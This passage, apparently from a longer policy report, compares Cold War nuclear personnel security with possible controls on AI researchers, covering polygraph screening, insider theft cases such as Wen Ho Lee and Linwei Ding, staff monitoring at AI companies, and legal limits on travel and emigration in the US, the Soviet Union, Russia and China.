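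The estimates therefore depend partly on which intelligence each historian imagines the Soviet Union lacking. Without Fuchs's description of the bomb, the Soviet project might have taken only months longer. Without any espionage, it would also have lacked reports on reactors and uranium plants, and the first warning, in September 1941, that Britain and the United States were taking the bomb seriously. A reasonable estimate is that everything the spies supplied saved one to two years, and the bomb design alone probably saved less.

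### How the Soviet Union watched its own scientists

Beria kept a representative at each important nuclear site, usually a general from the security police, who could report to him without going through the director. Other officers ran informers among the staff. Scientists generally assumed that somebody in the room would report what they said.

The leading Soviet designers had bodyguards around the clock. For about three years in the mid-1950s, KGB officers with the title of "secretaries" lived near Sakharov and went wherever he went. By his account, their job was to protect his life and to prevent undesirable contacts.

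Lev Landau, the theoretical physicist who led some of the most important calculations for the early Soviet bombs, had spent a year in prison under Stalin. He stopped working on weapons soon after Stalin died in 1953, because he was no longer afraid. In 1957 the KGB sent the party leadership a long report on him, compiled from informers and hidden microphones. It recorded him calling himself a learned slave and criticising the Soviet system in terms that would once have got him shot. The KGB had collected years of his private conversations and found dangerous opinions but apparently no evidence of spying, and he remained free.

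Soviet surveillance kept the bomb programme secret. Historians have found no Soviet counterpart to Fuchs, and in July 1949, weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for it. But it is hard to separate the effect of informers from the effects of Stalin's terror and of closed cities such as Arzamas-16, where a designer who wanted to contact the CIA would have struggled even to post a letter.

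Surveillance worked less well where people lived in ordinary flats. Adolf Tolkachev, a radar engineer at a secret institute in Moscow, spied for the CIA from 1979 to 1985. He signed out secret documents, took them home at lunchtime and photographed them. The KGB learned about him from a former CIA trainee rather than from anyone watching the institute.

### Testing everyone for a few spies

A security service that doesn't know which employees are spies can try testing them all. The usual American test is the polygraph, or lie detector, which records heart rate, breathing and sweating during questioning. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), written for the Department of Energy, worked out what would happen if 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, took the test.

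The calculation uses an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results depend on how much suspicion the examiner requires to fail someone. If the threshold is low enough to catch 8 of the 10 spies, about 16% of the 9,990 innocent employees also fail. That is 1,598 people, or about 200 for each spy caught. With a higher threshold, only 39 innocent employees fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass.

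If 5 of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies were leaking secrets, the proportion would be the same as in the Council's example, and every count would be half as large.

| | 10,000 employees, 10 spies | 5,000 AI researchers, 5 leakers |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensitive test** | | |
| Guilty people who fail | 8 | 4 |
| Guilty people who pass | 2 | 1 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 799 |
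| **Strict test** | | |
| Guilty people who fail | 2 | 1 |
| Guilty people who pass | 8 | 4 |
| Innocent people who fail | 39 | about 20 |

With the sensitive test, the companies would have 803 suspects. Full background investigations would cost $4.7 million at the government's price of $5,890 each. The companies could afford that, but 799 innocent people would have to work under suspicion, or stop work, until the investigators finished. The investigations might also miss the spies, since Fuchs passed several.

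The National Research Council expected polygraphs to be less accurate in real screening than these numbers suggest. It drew its estimates from 57 studies, nearly all about specific incidents such as mock crimes, in which the examiner could ask whether the person had taken a particular object. Screening questions are vaguer, and people may honestly disagree about whether they have ever mishandled a secret. The Council also warned that trained spies might learn to beat the test, and that truthful people from stigmatised groups may react in the same way as liars. The latter would be a serious problem in the AI industry, which has many Chinese researchers whom officials already suspect.

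The result depends heavily on how many people are guilty. If 500 of the 5,000 were breaking the rules, the sensitive test would catch 400 and wrongly fail 720, so more than a third of those who failed would be guilty. Screening therefore makes more sense for common offences. For rare offences, the Council accepted that polygraphs may frighten some people into behaving or confessing if they believe the test works, but it advised agencies to use a failed test only as a reason to investigate.

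In 2006 and 2007, the Department of Energy cut the number of employees covered by its polygraph testing programme from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

### The accusation against Wen Ho Lee

The large programme had grown out of a spy scare at Los Alamos. In 1995 the CIA obtained a Chinese document with accurate details of the W88, the most advanced American submarine warhead. Department of Energy officials looked for a leak and made Wen Ho Lee their main suspect. Lee was a Taiwanese-born American citizen who wrote computer codes for simulating nuclear explosions.

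Officials had some grounds to suspect Lee, who in 1982 had telephoned a scientist under FBI investigation for espionage and at first denied making the call. But the information about the W88 had gone to hundreds of people in several agencies and companies, and a later Justice Department review found that officials had narrowed the search to Lee far too early. Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said Lee's ethnicity was a major reason, which other officials denied.

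In December 1998 a Department of Energy contractor gave Lee a polygraph test and told him he had passed. The FBI later interpreted the same charts less favourably, and decided that he had also failed a test it gave him in February. In March 1999 agents interrogating him reminded him that the Rosenbergs had gone to the electric chair. The laboratory dismissed him the next day, while newspapers were reporting that China had stolen the warhead's design.

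Investigators did not properly examine his computer until then. They found that he had moved large quantities of secret weapons codes to an unsecured network and copied many of them onto portable tapes. The FBI had suspected him for almost three years but had not searched his computer, because agents thought they needed a warrant. He had already signed a form that allowed monitoring.

Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling secret information, but never with espionage. He spent nine months in solitary confinement. The case weakened badly when the lead FBI agent admitted giving inaccurate testimony about Lee's behaviour. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one felony, unlawfully retaining national defence information, and the government dropped the other 58 counts. The judge released him that day and apologised for how the government had treated him. In 2006 the government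 and five news organisations paid him about $1.6 million to settle a lawsuit over leaks of his private information.

Lee said he had made the tapes as backups and later destroyed them. Investigators never found them, and nobody has shown that he gave anything to China. But he had broken an important rule, and a routine check of file transfers would have caught him years earlier without anyone having to guess whether he was loyal.

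### Linwei Ding and theft from Google

The best-documented insider case at an AI company is from Google. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen with a US green card, joined in 2019 as an engineer working on the software that runs the company's AI data centres. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal account, including details of Google's own AI chips and the software that links thousands of them. During that time he was discussing a senior job with a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own company in China.

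According to the indictment, Ding copied text into a notes application on his work laptop, saved it as PDF files and uploaded those, which got past Google's automatic checks. While he was in China, an intern scanned his badge at the office so that he seemed to be at work (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). In December 2023, Google noticed some later uploads and questioned him, but he said he only wanted a record of his own work. Google reviewed his past activity at the end of that month, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a company.

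In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage (The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026)). In August Judge Vince Chhabria left the theft convictions in place but threw out the espionage counts, because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)).

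On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution (Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*). The judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort" to steal Google's property (Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions covered five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

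Some news reports that autumn still described Ding as having stolen for China, but the surviving convictions establish only that he stole from Google. They also show how light the penalty can be compared with the 14 years Fuchs received and the 15 Greenglass received. A programmer who expects to make a fortune from stolen files might accept the risk of a year in prison.

### How AI companies watch their staff

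On 13 October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an AI tool for employees to find out which executives would visit Saudi Arabia, and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to hire him for an AI venture. His lawyer calls the allegations out of character and points out that the only charge is illegal recording, and that prosecutors have not accused him of stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government.

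OpenAI was already training its staff to recognise spies. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes sessions in which employees hear about a friendly parent at a playground who turns out to be an agent, and about spies who seduce their targets. Staff are told not to wear the company's logo outside the office and to wipe their whiteboards in case a foreign service has recruited the cleaners. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. By November AI companies were hiring from American intelligence agencies, and OpenAI had reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026).

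Training of this kind may help an honest employee who becomes a target, but it does nothing to stop one who volunteers to spy. To guard against volunteers, a company has to limit what each person can access. Five people familiar with OpenAI told reporters that anyone with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their work, because most of the code was in one shared repository (The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*). The repository was so large and confusing that a thief might once have struggled to find anything useful, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work, including model weights, elsewhere under strict controls. In August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of the newspaper's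 sources.

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. Groves had made much the same choice during the war. Outsiders can't tell how much insider theft results. One security consultant told Mint that for every person caught, half a dozen more are not, but he offered no evidence, and his firm sells threat assessments.

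AI companies also disagree with some of their staff about what counts as a leak. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner warned OpenAI's board in a memo that China could easily infiltrate the company. OpenAI dismissed him the following year. He says the memo was a major reason, which OpenAI denies. In autumn 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers over accusations that they had shared confidential material (Riley 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). Monitoring that finds spies will also find employees who want to warn the public, and their employer decides how to treat them.

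Electronic monitoring could cover every researcher at work, because nearly everything they do leaves a record on a company computer. But like polygraph screening, it would produce many false alarms even with a low error rate, because nearly everyone it checked would be innocent. A system that monitored 5,000 people and wrongly flagged one in a thousand each working day would produce five false alarms a day, or about 1,250 a year. A security team could handle that many if each took an hour or two to check, and a file transfer is much easier to check than a suspicion about someone's loyalty.

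Following people outside work would take far more staff. A common rule of thumb is that watching one suspect around the clock takes about twenty officers. At that rate, watching 5,000 researchers would take 100,000 officers, more than twice the FBI's staff, so a government could watch only a few dozen suspects this way at a time.

American law would also limit this kind of surveillance of AI researchers. To tap a citizen's telephone in a spy case, the FBI normally has to convince a secret court that the person is probably working for a foreign power. In 1997, Justice Department lawyers thought the evidence against Wen Ho Lee was too weak to send to that court. A researcher who broke a ban alone at home would not be working for a foreign power, so the FBI would need enough evidence of a crime to get an ordinary criminal warrant.

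## Limits on foreign travel and emigration

A scientist who leaves the country is out of reach of its police, so the United States and the Soviet Union both sought to control who could leave. The United States refused passports to people it distrusted, until the Supreme Court began to limit that power in 1958. The Soviet Union let nobody leave without permission, and it kept some people from emigrating for well over a decade because they had once known secrets. Russia kept a milder version of the Soviet rule, which the European Court of Human Rights rejected in 2006 because anyone can send a secret abroad without travelling. That argument is weaker for skill, which is harder to pass on from a distance.

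### Passports and visas in the 1950s

In January 1952 the chemist Linus Pauling applied for a passport to attend a Royal Society meeting in London on the structure of proteins, where he had just made major discoveries. Ruth Shipley, who ran the State Department's Passport Division, refused. She wrote that the trip "would not be in the best interests of the United States" (Oregon State University's *Proteins, Passports, and the Prize (1950-1954)*). Pauling campaigned against nuclear weapons but had never helped build them, and had turned down an invitation to run the chemistry division at Los Alamos. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he recalled that officials also told him his anti-Communist statements weren't strong enough.

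Shipley ran the passport office from 1928 to 1955, and hardly anyone checked her decisions. Secretary of State Dean Acheson called her domain the "Queendom" of Passports, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Ruth Shipley Retires*. Pauling said that he missed the London conference, though he did get to England and France that summer. The same website's *Linus Pauling, Distinguished Scientist, Denied Passport For His Political Views* claims that bad publicity got him a limited passport in time for the conference, but that can't be right, because the conference took place on 1 May and the refusal became public on 11 May.

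Officials could also stop a trip by delaying a decision. Pauling wanted to attend the Indian Science Congress, which opened on 2 January 1954. On 31 December the State Department told him that it would not act on his passport application before 4 January, so he withdrew it, as he explained in a letter held by Oregon State University (1954). He got his passport back later that year, when he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

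Because of the 1952 refusal, a meeting about Pauling's work had to go ahead without him. The refusal probably did not prevent him from finding the structure of DNA, although it is often said that he would have found it if he had seen Rosalind Franklin's X-ray photographs in London. His colleague Robert Corey went to the meeting and saw some of her photographs, and Pauling did not visit her laboratory when he reached England a few months later.

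The United States kept foreign scientists out as well. A 1950 law barred most people who had ever belonged to a Communist organisation, and consuls applied it so cautiously that many applicants waited months for an answer. In 1952 the physicist Victor Weisskopf estimated that at least half of the foreign scientists who wanted to visit had difficulties. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gave up a professorship in Chicago because he could not get a visa, although he was a well-known critic of the Soviet Union. In 1954 the State Department refused a visa to Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, who had planned to spend a year at Princeton. It reversed the decision after American physicists protested, but by then he had arranged to go to India.

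Few of these refusals protected a weapons secret. Pauling knew none, and consuls who turned away visiting lecturers mostly prevented Americans from learning from them.

The rules for cleared staff today are narrower. Under a directive that took effect in 2017, people with access to classified information must submit an itinerary and get approval before a private trip abroad. They must also report close or continuing contacts with foreigners. Their agency can refuse a trip it considers too dangerous. Someone who goes anyway normally won't be stopped at the airport, but will lose their clearance and probably their job. These requirements end when the person gives up the clearance. A retired American weapons designer can go to Moscow on holiday, but discussing Restricted Data there would be a crime.

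### How far American law allows passport controls

The artist Rockwell Kent wanted to attend a meeting of the World Council of Peace in Helsinki. The State Department considered him a Communist and would not give him a passport unless he stated under oath whether he had ever belonged to the party. He refused on principle, as did Walter Briehl, a psychiatrist, and they sued. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4 in *Kent v. Dulles* (1958).

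Justice William Douglas wrote for the majority that the right to travel is part of the "liberty" that the Fifth Amendment protects. For most of American history, people could leave the country without a passport, except in wartime. Once Congress made passports compulsory in 1952, an official who refused someone a passport was in effect forbidding them to leave. Douglas concluded that Congress had approved refusals only for unlawful conduct or doubts about a person's citizenship or allegiance, not for beliefs or associations.

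The Court decided only what existing law allowed, so it did not have to say how far Congress could go with a new law. It also did not rule on the government's powers in wartime. The four dissenters argued that Congress had known for decades that officials refused passports on security grounds, and had approved the practice by renewing the law.

On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Dayton v. Dulles* for Weldon Bruce Dayton, a physicist with a job offer from a research institute in Bombay. The State Department had refused him a passport partly because he knew people it suspected of belonging to Julius Rosenberg's spy ring. The Court overturned the refusal because the stated reasons were the kind it had just rejected in Kent's case. It did not consider whether the government had better reasons that it was keeping secret.

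A passport rule could do little to stop someone determined to leave. Alfred Sarant, a friend of Dayton's and an engineer who had worked with Rosenberg, drove to Mexico in the summer of 1950, soon after the FBI questioned him. Nobody needed a passport to cross that border. He reached the Soviet bloc and, under a new name, helped found the Soviet microelectronics industry.

Congress had already passed a stricter law, which was not yet in force when Kent won. Once the government had ordered the Communist Party to register, any member who applied for a passport or used one could get up to five years in prison. In *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court struck this law down, six to three. The justices accepted that protecting national security was a legitimate aim but found the law far too broad. It treated all members alike, whether or not they knew what the party was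 doing, and ignored where they were going and why. A member who applied for a passport to visit a relative in Ireland would commit a crime, but could go to Canada to plot against the United States without breaking this law, because that trip needed no passport.

The Court said Congress could have chosen less drastic means, and it left open whether a narrower law would survive. Douglas went further in a separate opinion, arguing that, except in war, the government could stop a citizen from leaving only if it had grounds to detain that person. No majority has adopted his view. A year later, in *Zemel v. Rusk*, the Court let the State Department refuse to approve passports for travel to Cuba, because the restriction applied to everyone and depended on the destination rather than the traveller's opinions.

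Philip Agee lost the next major case. He had left the CIA and announced a campaign to expose its officers abroad. In 1979, while he was living in West Germany, the government revoked his passport under a regulation covering people whose activities were likely to cause "serious damage" to national security or foreign policy. The Christian Science Monitor's *'National security' again prompts high court ruling* reported that the Supreme Court upheld the revocation by seven votes to two.

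In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Haig v. Agee* (1981), Chief Justice Warren Burger found that Congress had implicitly approved the regulation. He pointed to a 1918 passport law, which Congress passed largely because it feared that "renegade Americans" would carry military information abroad. He also gave the freedom to travel abroad much less weight than Douglas had, writing that it was "subordinate to national security and foreign policy considerations" and weaker than the right to travel within the United States.

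The ruling is narrower than that phrase suggests. The U.S. Supreme Court emphasised that the regulation applied only where serious damage was likely, and Agee had already published the names of agents. The justices did not decide whether the government could take a passport from someone who knew something valuable but had done nothing wrong. Agee could still travel after the revocation because Grenada and later Nicaragua gave him passports.

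Congress has since restricted passports over much smaller matters. The State Department must refuse one to a parent who owes more than $2,500 in child support, and it can refuse people with large tax debts. Appeals courts have upheld both rules. Congress could therefore probably bar a researcher from going abroad to do prohibited work, if the law defined the work carefully and gave the researcher a hearing. A law that took passports from everyone who had worked at a leading AI company would be much closer to the one the Supreme Court struck down in 1964.

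### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China in 1935 and became one of its best rocket scientists. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, advised the Air Force during the war, and went to Germany in 1945 to question captured rocket engineers, including Wernher von Braun. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship.

In June 1950 the government withdrew Qian's clearance. The FBI believed that he had belonged to a Communist group in Pasadena in the 1930s, which he denied. Unable to continue much of his research, he decided to go back to China. Dan Kimball, the Under Secretary of the Navy, told officials that Qian was worth several divisions of troops and must not leave. Customs agents seized about 800 kilograms of his books and papers, and immigration officers held him for two weeks. Investigators never charged him with spying.

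Immigration officials ordered Qian's deportation in 1951 on the ground that he had been a Communist, while other officials forbade him to leave because of what he knew. They could keep him in the country because wartime and emergency travel laws required foreigners, as well as citizens, to follow the president's rules on departure. For five years he had to stay within Los Angeles County and report regularly to the immigration service. He kept his professorship at the California Institute of Technology and published *Engineering Cybernetics*, a textbook on automatic control. The government also stopped more than a hundred other Chinese students and scientists with technical training from going home.

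In 1955 American and Chinese diplomats began talks in Geneva about citizens each country was holding. China released eleven captured American airmen, and the United States let Qian go. By then American officials thought much of his secret knowledge was out of date. He sailed in September, and the following year he took charge of China's new missile research academy.

Kimball later called Qian's treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did". China flew its first ballistic missile in November 1960, launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966, and put a satellite into orbit in 1970.

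The restriction kept him out of China for as long as it lasted. No evidence has emerged that he sent secrets home in those five years, though much of what he knew was also in the open literature. The delay made his information less valuable, as officials had hoped, but he could still plan a research programme and train engineers, and China needed those skills more than the information. He also spent part of the time writing a textbook that became useful there.

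But China would almost certainly have built missiles without Qian, though perhaps several years later. The missile it flew in 1960 was a copy of a Soviet design, and Soviet engineers had helped with it until that summer. China also had other scientists trained in America and Europe, and it put enormous resources into the work.

The United States chose to let him go, so the case also doesn't show that a government can't keep someone indefinitely. It is better evidence that a government can create the risk it fears. A man who had asked for citizenship the year before might well have stayed if officials had trusted him. His biographer Iris Chang found no convincing proof that he had been a Communist. But he had family in China and told his deportation hearing that he owed allegiance to its people, so he might have gone back anyway.

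### Soviet exit permission

Soviet citizens needed exit permission from the state for every trip abroad, even to a short conference. A scientist had to get a character reference signed by the institute's director, its party secretary and the head of its trade union. The file then went to party officials and the KGB. Many applicants got an answer only a day or two before departure, or never got one, and the authorities usually kept a husband, wife or child at home. Even an experienced traveller could suddenly become *nevyezdnoi*, barred from leaving the country, and never learn why.

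Past weapons work could restrict a scientist's foreign travel for decades. Yakov Zeldovich left the weapons programme in the mid-1960s and became a leading astrophysicist, but did not visit a Western country until 1982.

Emigration was even harder. From the early 1970s the Soviet government let substantial numbers of Jews leave for Israel, along with some ethnic Germans and Armenians. Applicants needed an invitation from a relative abroad and a reference from their employer, who often dismissed them for asking. Those the government refused became known as refuseniks. It most often cited secrecy as the reason, and officials did not have to say what the secret was or when the restriction would end.

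Vladimir Slepak, a radio engineer, applied to emigrate from the Soviet Union in 1970 and left in 1987. Alexander Lerner, a specialist in automatic control, applied in 1971 and waited until 1988, although he insisted that he knew no secrets. Some families had to stay because of work that a father or son-in-law had done. Many refuseniks, as people denied exit visas were called, took jobs as lift operators or boiler attendants, and the scientists among them held seminars in private flats to keep up with their fields.

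More than 50,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1979, but only about 900 left in 1984, after relations with the United States had collapsed. Secrecy can't explain the drop, because the number of people who knew secrets can't have grown that much in five years. The government was using exit permission for bargaining, and the secrecy rule gave it a reason to refuse almost any engineer.

In August 1972 the Soviet government decreed that emigrants had to repay the cost of their higher education, which for someone with an advanced degree came to many years' salary. It stopped collecting the money in 1973, after protests at home and abroad. This tax is the clearest Soviet example of a limit based on training rather than knowledge of secrets. Such a limit is broad, and this one applied to teachers and doctors as much as to physicists.

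Andrei Sakharov lost his access to secret work in 1968, after his essay calling for intellectual freedom and cooperation with the West appeared abroad. When he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, the Soviet authorities would not let him collect it because he knew state secrets. His wife, Elena Bonner, who was already in Italy for eye treatment, accepted it for him in Oslo.

In January 1980, after Sakharov criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, the police put him on a plane to Gorky, an industrial city closed to foreigners, without a trial. A policeman sat outside his flat, and agents stole his manuscripts more than once. In 1981 he and Bonner went on hunger strike until the government let their daughter-in-law join her husband in the United States, though she had never had access to anything secret. He went on hunger strike again to get permission for Bonner to have heart surgery abroad,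 and doctors force-fed him.

In February 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev told a French newspaper that Sakharov could not leave the Soviet Union because he still knew secrets of special importance. Sakharov had not seen a secret document for over seventeen years. Gorbachev let him return to Moscow that December, and in November 1988 Sakharov made his first trip abroad, to the United States.

The Soviet Union had a security reason to keep Sakharov in the country in the first years after 1968, since he understood its thermonuclear weapons as well as anyone. By the 1980s the reason was mostly political. He could have described a bomb to any foreign visitor while he lived in Moscow, and nobody has shown that he revealed a secret. The government sent him to Gorky to stop him from talking to journalists.

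### The Russian rule and the judges in Strasbourg

A Soviet law of May 1991 gave citizens the right to leave the country, except for people who knew state secrets. Russia replaced it in August 1996 with a law that set time limits on the restriction. The state can refuse a travel passport to anyone who has had access to information classified as top secret or in the higher category of "special importance", and who has signed a contract accepting the restriction. The ban lasts up to five years from the person's last access, but a government commission can extend it to ten.

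Arkadiy Bartik challenged the rule at the European Court of Human Rights in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006). He had worked since 1977 for Raduga, a state design bureau that developed rockets. In 1989 he agreed in writing not to visit embassies or contact foreigners without permission. He handed in his secret notebooks and resigned in August 1996, one day after the new law took effect. A few months later his father, who lived in Germany, fell ill. Bartik applied for a passport to visit him, but the authorities refused him one until 2001 because of what Raduga had told them about his work. Russian courts considered only whether the information was still secret.

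The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Russia had violated Bartik's right to leave his country. It accepted that national security could justify a travel restriction in principle, but could not see how this one protected it. The ban had made sense in the Soviet Union, where the state also read letters, prohibited emigration and forbade unsupervised contact with foreigners, so a traveller might have been the only way for a secret to get out. By the 1990s Russians could write to, telephone and meet whomever they liked, so stopping Bartik from visiting his sick father no longer protected any secrets. The Court awarded €3,000 for distress to Bartik, who had been unable to travel abroad for 24 years, counting from his first day at Raduga.

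The judges also cited Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that gives everyone the right to leave any country. A state may limit this right by law if necessary for reasons such as national security or public order. In 1999 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said in General Comment 27 that a restriction must achieve its purpose, intrude as little as possible and be proportionate. In the committee's view, a state fails this test if it prevents someone from leaving "merely on the ground that he or she is the holder of 'State secrets'".

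Russia made a different argument in the European Court of Human Rights case *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), claiming that foreign spies or terrorists might kidnap Sergey Soltysyak, a former army officer who had served at the Baikonur space centre and knew the details of secret rocket launches. The judges called this "mere conjecture", because nobody had assessed the risk to him personally. They noted that Russia was by then the only one of the Council of Europe's 47 members that still had such a ban on private travel. Unlike Bartik, Soltysyak had signed a contract that allowed for a five-year travel restriction, and had received a 20% pay rise. The authorities miscounted the five years, however, and kept him in the country for about eight months longer than their own rule allowed.

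The European Court of Human Rights' *Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018) combined ten complaints and showed that the rule stopped some people from travelling after they left secret work, though they had gone abroad while doing it. Gennadiy Berkovich designed air-defence weapons, and his employer sent him to France, China and Greece while he was handling secrets, then kept his passport after he resigned. Igor Boldyrev, an army officer, visited his parents in Estonia more than ten times while he was serving, but could not go once he had left the army. A Moscow court ruled that his mother's poor health was "of no legal significance", and he later missed her funeral. An investigator for the security service had to stay in Russia because he had seen a secret file on a theft.

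The judges reasoned that if the restriction was meant to protect these men from foreign agents, Russia should have worried most while they still had access to current secrets. They called the government's safety argument disingenuous. They also rejected the claim that the men had consented, because the contracts were standard forms and nobody could keep the job without signing. The restriction remained in force after the men left their jobs and lost the pay rise.

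Russia's Constitutional Court had partly agreed in 2012. It upheld the law but told officials to consider what a person knew, whether it was still sensitive and why the person wanted to travel. According to the judges in Strasbourg, the Russian courts kept checking only the paperwork. When Russia joined the Council of Europe in 1996, it promised to drop the restriction, but 22 years later it had not changed the law.

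The men won compensation, but the rule remained. The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/ResDH(2019)165* (2019) closed the Bartik and Soltysyak cases because both men were free to travel, and left the question of changing Russian law to the Berkovich case. The Council expelled Russia in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine (New Dosh). The Council of Europe (2025) maintains that Russia must still carry out the judgments. Russia has instead tightened its restrictions. Since December 2023, people under a travel ban have had to surrender their passports within five days of learning about the ban.

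### When the thing to be contained is a skill

The Strasbourg judges found no link between the restriction and its purpose, but their reasoning concerned information. Bartik could have described what he remembered of a rocket design in a letter, but he could not have passed on his experience as a team leader that way. Such experience is tacit knowledge, which newcomers to weapons design needed about five years to acquire. If a government's aim is to keep a skill from spreading, the restriction may be linked to its purpose.

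The Berkovich judgment contains some evidence for this. A Russian court explained that Berkovich's employer had sent him abroad because the work required "his personal participation" and nobody who knew fewer secrets could replace him. So the employer thought a letter or a telephone call would not be enough for at least some tasks.

In an older case, Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist at Britain's atomic research centre, defected to the Soviet Union during a family holiday in Italy in the summer of 1950. He and his family flew to Stockholm and then Helsinki, where they disappeared. Five years later he appeared in Moscow and said that he was working on peaceful research. Historians still argue about whether he had been a spy, but the Soviet Union had gained a first-rate nuclear physicist, which it could not have done through letters alone. A ban on private travel would probably have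 stopped him.

AI researchers can pass on their skills from home far more easily than a bomb designer could. They work on computers, and much of what a newcomer learns from an experienced colleague comes from going through code and failed experiments together, which they can do over a video link. An engineer at her desk in California could help rescue a failing training run in another country. To prevent this, a government would have to monitor her calls and messages as well as her travel. This would recreate the combination of controls that the judges described as the historical basis for the Soviet ban.

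A ban on superintelligence would give governments a better reason to restrict travel, which the Strasbourg cases did not cover. The Russian government was trying to stop people from disclosing information, whereas a government enforcing a ban would be trying to stop them from doing prohibited work. Police can question a researcher who lives in their country, search her computers and arrest her if she breaks the law, but they can't do so if she moves to a country outside the agreement. She could email her knowledge there from home, but she would still face prosecution.

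This supports a limit on taking certain jobs abroad much more than a limit on travel. Someone who moves abroad for three years can do far more research and train far more people than someone who spends a week with a sick parent. When the judges decided Soltysyak's case, Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine still restricted permanent emigration by people who had known secrets, but not private trips. The judges mentioned these rules but didn't rule on them. General Comment 27 gives less support for treating the two differently, because it protects both emigration and short visits and says that the right to leave doesn't depend on the purpose of the journey.

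If a rule bans foreign jobs but allows visits, researchers can leave as visitors and stay abroad. Bartik asked to visit his father in Germany and, once he had a passport, went to live in the United States. A government could demand a deposit or a return date, but neither would deter someone who had been offered a fortune by a foreign state. It would have better legal grounds for stopping a researcher from travelling if it already suspected them of breaking the ban. The European Court has accepted travel restrictions during criminal proceedings, and American judges routinely take the passports of defendants who might flee.

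The five-year limit is harder to adapt because it depends on secrets losing their value, as Qian's partly did. AI secrets would normally lose theirs quickly, as algorithmic progress made older methods obsolete, but a successful ban would slow that progress. What a researcher knew when the ban began would stay near the frontier for much longer, so there would be no obvious date to let her leave the country. Her skills would fade if she stopped using them, but permitted AI work would maintain many of them.

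The number of people under restriction would grow in the meantime. If the leading companies replaced 15% of their 5,000 technical staff each year, a five-year rule would eventually cover 8,750 current and former employees, and a ten-year rule would cover 12,500. These totals exclude university researchers who never signed a contract. A government could hardly claim that these researchers had consented, and the judges gave little weight to consent even from people who had signed.

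Few governments with large AI industries would have to answer to the Strasbourg court for stopping people from leaving. Britain, where Google does much of its AI research, has signed but never ratified the protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights that contains the right to leave, so the rulings against Russia don't bind it. Britain is bound by the UN treaty, but the UN committee can't force it to comply. The United States ratified the UN treaty in 1992 but declared that nobody could enforce it directly in American courts. China, which has restricted the travel of some AI researchers since 2025, has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

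American law already has one rule that can stop people from leaving because of what they know, but it applies only to foreigners. A federal regulation, 8 CFR 215.3, lets officials block a foreigner's departure if an enemy or potential enemy might use his or her "technical or scientific training and knowledge" against the United States or its allies. The wording comes from the period when the government held Qian. By the rough estimate used earlier for clearances, 1,400 to 2,800 of the 4,000 technical staff at leading American AI companies are not US citizens. The government can't refuse them passports, because other countries issue them, but it could try to use this regulation to keep them from leaving.

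A government that wanted to stop AI researchers from leaving the country would probably have to act without warning. Qian Xuesen booked passage to China within three months of losing his clearance, and a researcher who expected a travel ban could fly out the same day.

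## China's travel controls on AI researchers since 2025

China has come closer than any other country to putting AI researchers under the travel rules that nuclear scientists once faced. In early 2025, officials advised leading researchers not to travel to the United States. By the autumn of 2026, some researchers needed approval for any trip abroad, as did some of their spouses and children. Most public information about the approval requirement comes from anonymous sources who spoke to Bloomberg. Beijing has published a separate exit rule that is narrower on paper, applying only to people who have broken the law.

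| Date | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Advice to top AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States | Wall Street Journal report |
| March 2026 | Exit ban on two founders of the AI company Manus | Financial Times report, unnamed sources |
| May 2026 | Approval requirement for selected people at private AI companies | Bloomberg report, unnamed sources |
| 31 July 2026, in force from 15 September | Exit bans for breaking technology-export rules | Published order |
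| 28 September 2026 | Approval requirement for close relatives of some key people | Bloomberg report, unnamed sources |
| 16 October 2026 | Proposed export controls on advanced AI | Published draft |

### From advice to approval

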